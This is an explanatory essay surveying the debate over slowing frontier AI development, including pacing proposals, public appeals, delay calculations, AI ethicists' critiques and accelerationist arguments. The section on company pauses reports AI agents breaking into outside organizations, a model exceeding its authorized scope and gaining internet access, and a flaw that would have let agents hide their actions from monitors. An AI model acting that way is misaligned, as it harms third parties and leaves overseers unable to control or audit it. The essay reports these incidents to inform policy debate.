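1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
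3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

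The main dispute between people who want pacing and people who want a halt is over how long alignment will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. He and his colleagues also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would buy. Their median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, are:

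| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Even the longer waiting period would therefore provide much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for, although it is only one of his five principles. The shorter period may still be useful as practice.

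Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the alignment work, which would make a short delay more valuable. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that people may have no good reason to trust any that could. Amodei has not shown that a year or two is enough, and MIRI cannot show that decades are necessary.

### Five public appeals

The main public appeals since 2023 differ in how much they demand and in who supported them.

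| Appeal | Request | Supporters | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Musk, Bengio and thousands of others | The leading companies kept developing new models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | The companies kept building; the statement named no measure |
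| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Tens of thousands of people, including Hinton and Bengio | No ban; MIRI published its draft treaty the next month |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
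| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, then coordination among democracies and with authoritarian states | Amodei, with public support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for evaluators; Trump refused a slowdown |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only one of the first three appeals, the extinction statement, which a person could support while building AI as fast as before. Amodei still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People who favored the pause can reply that companies and governments would have had three more years to prepare for the models he now worries about.

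The signers of the July 2026 letter wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Early signers included Amodei, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

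In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They are uncertain about the risk but recommend preparing the option now, because some of the preparation would have little downside even if the fears prove exaggerated.

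Amodei published his September essay four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* says Coxon's claims helped prompt the executives' calls for a slowdown, though Amodei gives other reasons in the essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised. He welcomes the access but says it falls short of an employee's, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

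### Is delay worth it at 5%?

Suppose someone has a P(doom) of 5% and thinks a two-year delay spent on safety would lower it to 3%. The delay would then save about 164 million lives in expectation (2% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive).

But advanced AI might have saved some of the people who would die during the delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths from its first day, the two-year delay would result in about 124 million deaths. The delay would still be worth it. But if the delay lowered the risk only to 4%, it would not be worth it, because it would save 82 million lives and lose 124 million.

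More generally, counting only people alive today, a delay of *T* years is worth it roughly when

Δp × 8.2 billion > *f* × 62 million × *T*

where Δp is the reduction in risk and *f* is the share of deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI would have prevented all of them (*f* = 1), each year of delay must reduce the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. A 5% risk cannot fall by more than five points, so on these assumptions no delay longer than about six and a half years could be worth it, even if it removed the risk entirely. A 30-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 23 points. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of deaths, the longest worthwhile delay at 5% rises to about 26 years. So a person with a low P(doom) can favor a short slowdown, but needs a further reason to support a halt of several decades.

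Future generations could supply that reason. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, so someone who counts their lives may accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worth it on that view. In his 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist, and reaches a very different result. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

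(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

Bostrom's calculation compares launching now with never launching. When he includes the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years, though it is often zero when the risk is low. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. MIRI wants to stop before anyone trains AGI, because it thinks a pause after that point may come too late.

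The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the conclusion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* abhorrent. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic worried that people would quote its calculation to support acceleration and leave out its moral and practical assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a reason to worry about who makes the decision. It finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even larger risk.

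Other drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If those dangers carried a 1% annual risk of extinction that AI would have removed, a two-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk and cancel the gain in the first example. Delay would also do harm if nobody used the time to improve safety, or if a more careless developer took the lead.

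### Objections

Critics say that nobody can test whether superintelligence would kill everyone. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that Bostrom never defines intelligence in measurable terms. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which rules out a safe experiment. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as whether current systems obey instructions. People who want to keep building AI have the same problem. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but thezvi objects that he explains neither why he thinks it can nor how he would find out otherwise. The lack of a test is a good reason to distrust a P(doom) of 95%, but it is a weaker objection to someone who favors delay because of a 5% risk, since it gives nobody grounds to put the risk at zero.

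China complicates proposals for one country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They propose a treaty that each side can verify by inspecting chips, with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against countries that break it. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, if China refused a deal. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

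None of them can promise that China would agree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which gives Beijing some reason to read the plan that way. Still, the possibility that China would refuse is a much stronger objection to a pause by one country than to preparing for an agreement.

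Rules that slow every company could also protect those already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic should not help set the pace when it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei lends this suspicion some support by writing that coordinated pacing would let companies make AI safer without giving up commercial advantage. He replies that self-regulation is not enough, and wants legislation that leaves companies liable for harm and states free to adopt stricter rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei models the evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. The objection applies less to MIRI's treaty, since a ban on large training runs would restrict the leading companies most.

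The treaty carries a different danger, because a government that tracks chips and questions researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company did build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

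## AI ethicists and the case for attending to present harms

AI ethicists also worry that a few people will control a powerful technology, but they think this has already happened. Companies and governments use AI to help decide who gets hired, who gets a loan and whom the police visit, and the people harmed by those decisions rarely had a say in them. Ethicists want regulators to deal with these uses before turning to AI systems that don't exist yet.

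### Harms already under way

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, because facial recognition software had matched his photograph to video of a shoplifter. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter such text out of ChatGPT.

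Ethicists trace these harms to the institutions that build and buy AI as much as to the software. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that when a system does harm, AI safety researchers tend to suspect that its developers specified the wrong objective, while ethicists tend to suspect that it has absorbed an existing injustice and is applying it on a larger scale. Safety researchers ask how to align a system with human values, and ethicists ask whose values those are. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 texts in several languages and found cases in which the model altered or reversed the values they expressed.

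It is harder to say how much harm AI adds, because people and older methods also discriminate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes anonymous comments from surveyed experts. One described statistical formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked what the resulting deaths should be compared with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance would not cover. This difficulty applies to any estimate of AI's total harm, but it matters less when a developer could have found the error by testing the system on the people it would affect.

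### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of the ethicists' case against large language models. The paper asks whether the models had become too big and who was being harmed by their growth.

Some of the present harms are environmental. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one unusually intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Rising seas may cover the Maldives by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Google researchers calculated later in 2021 that the emissions estimate was about 88 times too high. But the harm can still fall on people the models do not serve, whatever the exact figure. Bender and colleagues also noted that running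 a popular model may take far more energy than training it.

Their second argument concerns the text that models learn from. A huge collection of web pages looks as if it must represent everyone, but some people's words drop out at each stage:

1. **Writing.** OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.
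2. **Staying.** Harassment drives some people off large sites. Twitter suspended the accounts of some users who had received death threats while leaving up the accounts that sent them.
3. **Filtering.** The makers of one large dataset threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. The list removed pornography, but it also removed pages on which gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives.

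A model trained on what remains will overrepresent the views of people who already dominate public discussion. It may also preserve old views, because social movements change how people talk and companies cannot afford to retrain a large model each time. Developers can test only for the biases they think of, and the testing tools are unreliable. One widely used program rated sentences as more toxic just because they mentioned a marginalized group.

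Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document, because without documentation nobody can trace a harm back to the data or hold anyone responsible for it. The leading companies instead trained on far more text and published less about it.

The title refers to the claim that language models string words together without understanding them, which is the LLM skeptics' main subject. The ethicists worry about what happens when readers assume there is a mind behind fluent text. People may trust a machine's mistakes, and extremists can produce plausible propaganda cheaply.

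Much of the paper's evidence about bias comes from models such as BERT and GPT-2, whose developers had not trained them to refuse abusive requests. We can infer little about current chatbots from the rates researchers measured in those models. The argument about whose words go into the training data remains more relevant, since developers still rely on the web.

### Gebru's departure from Google

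According to Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. Google then told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the company's employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

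Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a letter in Gebru's support. Bender (2021) credits six collaborators in the slides for her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, but the published paper lists only three. One of the three is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

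Dean's complaint about efficiency had some merit, as the correction to the carbon estimate suggests. But reviewers normally handle such gaps by asking for revisions, and the conference accepted the paper. Ethicists took the episode as proof that a company will not let its employees hold it to account. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from large technology companies.

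### TESCREAL

Gebru next turned to the ideas behind AGI. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by making their lives much longer. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

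DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper by Gebru and Torres that traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they ranked people by supposed intelligence. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices along with the hope of creating a superior successor to humanity. They say the promise of utopia can make harm to poor or marginalized people today seem acceptable, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets companies avoid accountability.

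But an argument's origins do not make it wrong. Whether a superintelligence would resist correction depends on how such machines would work, not on the history of eugenics. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears after careers in machine learning, and critics still need to answer their reasons, whatever the Extropians believed.

The history is better evidence about motives. It may help explain why wealthy people fund AGI, and it gives some reason to ask whether they will weigh the interests of the poor fairly. Even here the label is imprecise, because it groups people who want to ban superintelligence with people racing to build it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether it tells us anything. Globaia, in its summary of the paper, cautions that many people linked to these movements do not hold all of the views described.

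Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify which tests a safe one would have to pass. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe but warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Researchers have tested the claim of distraction mainly on the public, though funders and lawmakers could also be distracted.

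Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate ones, the group that read about existential risks should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does.

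| Study, all in 2024 | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate risks |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May | 3,000 in the US and UK | Impact down 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
| June | 4,800 in the US | No significant effect on capability, likelihood or impact after correction |

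The May result is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur. In the June study, impact ratings rose by 0.11 points. The reported P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. In February and June, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

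A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in concluding from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants answered questions right after reading a few headlines, which tells us little about the effect of years of coverage. More importantly, survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but funders have limited money and legislatures have limited time. The experiments did not measure funding or lawmaking, which are what ethicists mostly complain about.

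The evidence on funding and lawmaking is thin. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI risk could have paid for a great deal of research on discrimination, but effective altruists might otherwise have spent the money on malaria or animal welfare. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts facial recognition and regulates the most capable general-purpose models, so legislators can address both kinds of risk in one law. Researchers also disagree about whether the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, neglects present harms. Roytburg and Miller fault it for largely ignoring bias and fairness, while Saeri and colleagues say it covers risks ranging from algorithmic bias to loss of control.

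Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilize people, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If they are right, slowdown advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

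### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller looked for the split between safety and ethics among researchers themselves. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with either field. They sorted these by counting safety and ethics keywords. Papers with keywords from only one field counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The near-equal totals give no sign that safety had crowded ethics out of these conferences, though they cannot show how much ethics research there would otherwise have been.

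Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one community. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That seems unlikely, because by their own count 51% of these authors are mixed rather than specialists. The figure would make more sense if they left out ties to mixed authors or counted ties between two mixed authors as ties within one group, but they do not say which they did.

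The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration arises because a few prolific people connect any large research network, not because the two fields are divided.

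The share of author pairs that a chain of five co-authorships can link is a better sign of separation. Such a chain links 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But it links only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethicists are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The keywords also fit the public camps poorly. "Jailbreaking", which means tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, counts as a safety term, though a researcher can study it without fearing human extinction. The study is good evidence that people tend to publish with others who use the same vocabulary, but weaker evidence that two hostile camps refuse to work together.

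### How specialists rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in AI risk to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers, over three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts estimated the chance of different levels of harm by 2030, first if nothing changed and then if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

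The five risks with the highest average severity include concerns of both camps:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

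Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. "Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy, so these are not estimates of extinction. The estimates may be too high, since experts rated only risks in their own specialties and some had volunteered for the study.

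Discrimination is not in the top five, but the scoring may understate how seriously some experts take it. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, one expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of "substantial" harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of "severe" harm (level 4), for an average of 3.3. The top risks averaged 3.49. This expert was certain of at least substantial harm but ruled out catastrophe, so ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe would put discrimination last on the expert's list.

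Precautions reassured experts more about misaligned AI than about some of the ethicists' concerns. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%, while the chance from environmental harm stayed at 12% and from inequality and unemployment at 11%. Experts said such risks persist because of economics and politics, which a company's safety team cannot fix.

When experts named their three greatest concerns out of 24 risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralization, and no risk came close to a majority. Saeri and colleagues found more agreement about who is exposed. Experts considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions highly vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. This matches the ethicists' complaint that the people harmed are rarely the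 ones who decide. One expert pointed out that a bank with a biased model is exposed to some risk, but the person refused a loan is far more exposed and never used the system. A few experts, including one who compared AI developers to knife makers, put more of the blame on users.

### Rules that both camps want

Roytburg and Miller write that both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause. However, the most prominent ethicists did not support it. Within days of the pause letter, the researchers credited on "Stochastic Parrots" published a statement criticizing the letter for fearmongering and hype about imaginary digital minds. They agreed with some of its other recommendations, such as marking AI-generated content. They also wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. The letter's own recommendations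 included outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI.

The two camps still agree most clearly on disclosure, independent audits and liability. An auditor with access to a company's models could look for both racial bias and deception, and Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help with both. The two camps' advice on AGI would also have much the same result, because a developer who built only systems for defined tasks, as Gebru and Torres recommend, would never build the machine that MIRI fears.

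AI ethicists and people who worry about future systems disagree about measures that address only one kind of harm. A limit on the computing power used in training would not help someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a small, old program. Testing hiring software for bias would not reveal whether a future system was hiding its goals. MIRI's draft treaty would allow the continued use of models that ethicists want regulators to restrict now.

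## The people building AI and those who want it built faster

Most of the rules that ethicists and slowdown advocates want would apply to a handful of companies. The people who run and fund those companies nearly all want to keep building, but for opposite reasons. Many leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind believe that powerful AI is dangerous but coming anyway, so careful developers should lead its development. Accelerationists such as Andreessen and Sacks, along with Huang of Nvidia, believe that the danger is exaggerated and that delay does the real harm. OpenAI's own leaders are also divided. Altman says he wants a slower pace. But according to Texas Public Radio, Brockman, the company's president, founded a political fund with Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, that campaigns against candidates who favor regulation.

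### The case for taking part

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Builders still argue that a careful company does more good by building powerful AI than by abstaining, provided that someone will soon build it whatever any one company does, that the outcome depends on how careful the leading developers are, and that a careful company can stay at the front without making everyone else go faster. Anthropic also argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study.

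Sacks finds this incoherent. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he asks why Amodei runs a frontier AI company if he thinks frontier AI will end humanity. Huang said in October that people with such fears "really ought to stop working on it", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. But Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% and expected AI otherwise to go "really, really great", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted him in 2024. The objection would be decisive against someone who thought catastrophe certain, but Amodei can stay without contradicting himself if his leaving would not lower the risk.

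### Does joining the race speed it up?

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a careful company can enter the field without making others go faster. A new company competes for researchers, chips and customers, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because of Google, which had bought DeepMind. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a safety-first company. Musk founded xAI although he has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, according to Business Standard. All of these founders could say that AI was coming anyway, and each new company made that claim more accurate for later founders.

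A rough calculation shows what the assumption has to establish. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company ends up in the lead, and *d* the amount by which its leadership would lower the risk of catastrophe. Let *s* be the number of years by which its entry brings dangerous AI forward, and *r* the reduction in risk that each of those years of preparation would have provided. Joining then makes the world safer only if

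*q* × *d* > *r* × *s*

Suppose the company has a 40% chance of leading and would lower the risk by 5 percentage points if it did, for an expected reduction of 2 points. If a year of preparation would also lower the risk by 2 points, joining the race does good only if it speeds AI up by less than a year. The company might do some good without leading, since rivals can copy its safety methods. But nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the speedup, *s*, is especially hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

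Anthropic once held back a product because it was worried about speeding up AI progress. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the race anyway. People at Anthropic can fairly take this as evidence that holding back alone achieves little.

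The company's position has changed since then. Alberto describes the frontier in September 2026 as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Sacks told the two companies "You guys are the frontier" and said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. A leader cannot argue, as a company far behind could, that its withdrawal would change nothing. But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, puts Meta's openly available models only about four months behind the best closed ones. A halt by the two leaders alone might therefore delay progress by only a few months, though perhaps more if their rivals learn by copying them.

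### Pledges and pauses

A careful developer makes a difference only if it acts differently from a careless one when caution requires sacrifices. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

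The change follows from the company's own reasoning, since a developer that stops while level with a careless rival gives the rival the lead. But the change also removes much of the benefit that was supposed to justify joining the race, because a promise to stop only when well ahead commits the company to very little when competition is close. This makes *d* smaller in the calculation above.

Both leading companies nevertheless stopped some work later that year. Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives its length. Anthropic described its own pause in a post on August 31. The Straits Times reported the end of OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and Reuters reported the canceled release.

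| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run | About two weeks; the large run waited until August 28 | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests |
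| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests |

These decisions show that a leading company can slow down without a law, a treaty or its rivals' consent, and Altman accepts this. Amodei had asked for government help because antitrust law might forbid competitors from agreeing on a pace, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

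The pauses are weaker evidence that either company would stop for long, because they came after something had gone wrong and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, said they had found new weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Altman has also said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that society might have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Shelving a product is better evidence, because it probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. It would be even better evidence if a company held back a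 model before any accident, while a competitor was selling a better one.

### The accelerationists' case

Andreessen made the case for speed in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he expects AI to improve medicine, science and even warfare, where he thinks better advice to commanders would reduce bloodshed (Andreessen, 2023). His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October and opens with "We are being lied to" (Hagy, 2023).

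His first reason for dismissing the fears is that people had similar ones about earlier technologies. According to *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), every technology that matters has caused a moral panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. The list omits warnings that proved correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask how a new technology would cause harm, but they don't show whether a particular warning is false.

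On the website of a16z, his venture capital firm, Andreessen argues that AI is a computer program that people own and control like any other technology, and that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the slowdown advocates' argument does not depend on AI being alive. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and whether the agents wanted anything made no difference to Hugging Face.

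In the manifesto, Andreessen treats growth as progress and technology as the only perpetual source of growth. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counts 113 uses of "we believe" and calls the manifesto a creed. But Andreessen also argues that earlier automation created more jobs than it destroyed. On medicine, he claims that slowing AI will cause deaths, which he likens to murder.

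The medical argument depends on how dangerous AI is. By Bostrom's figures, a delay can save more lives than are lost by waiting if it lowers the risk of extinction enough. Delay is therefore clearly harmful only if the danger is close to zero or if waiting would not reduce it, and the promise of better medicine cannot prove either.

Huang told CBS in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. A month later he dismissed Hinton's estimate of 10% or more by saying that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports. Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. That is a problem for Hinton's estimate too, but a bigger one for Huang's claim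 of certainty.

Huang and Sacks both acknowledge safety concerns. Huang said in August that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He regards safety as an engineering problem and wants AI systems to help monitor other AI systems. In 2025, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said people were exaggerating them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his biggest worry, that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a being with moral status that may reject human instructions. Slowdown advocates fear something similar, but Sacks expects it to result from a developer's bad choice, while MIRI expects it even from developers who try to prevent it.

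Andreessen considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and Sacks argues that China would race ahead if the United States paused. This objection applies mainly to a pause by one country, and it fits some accelerationists' other positions better than it fits others'. Huang opposes restrictions on chip exports and has clashed with Amodei over them, though someone who mainly wanted to beat China might be expected to favor them. Huang argues that selling chips abroad keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

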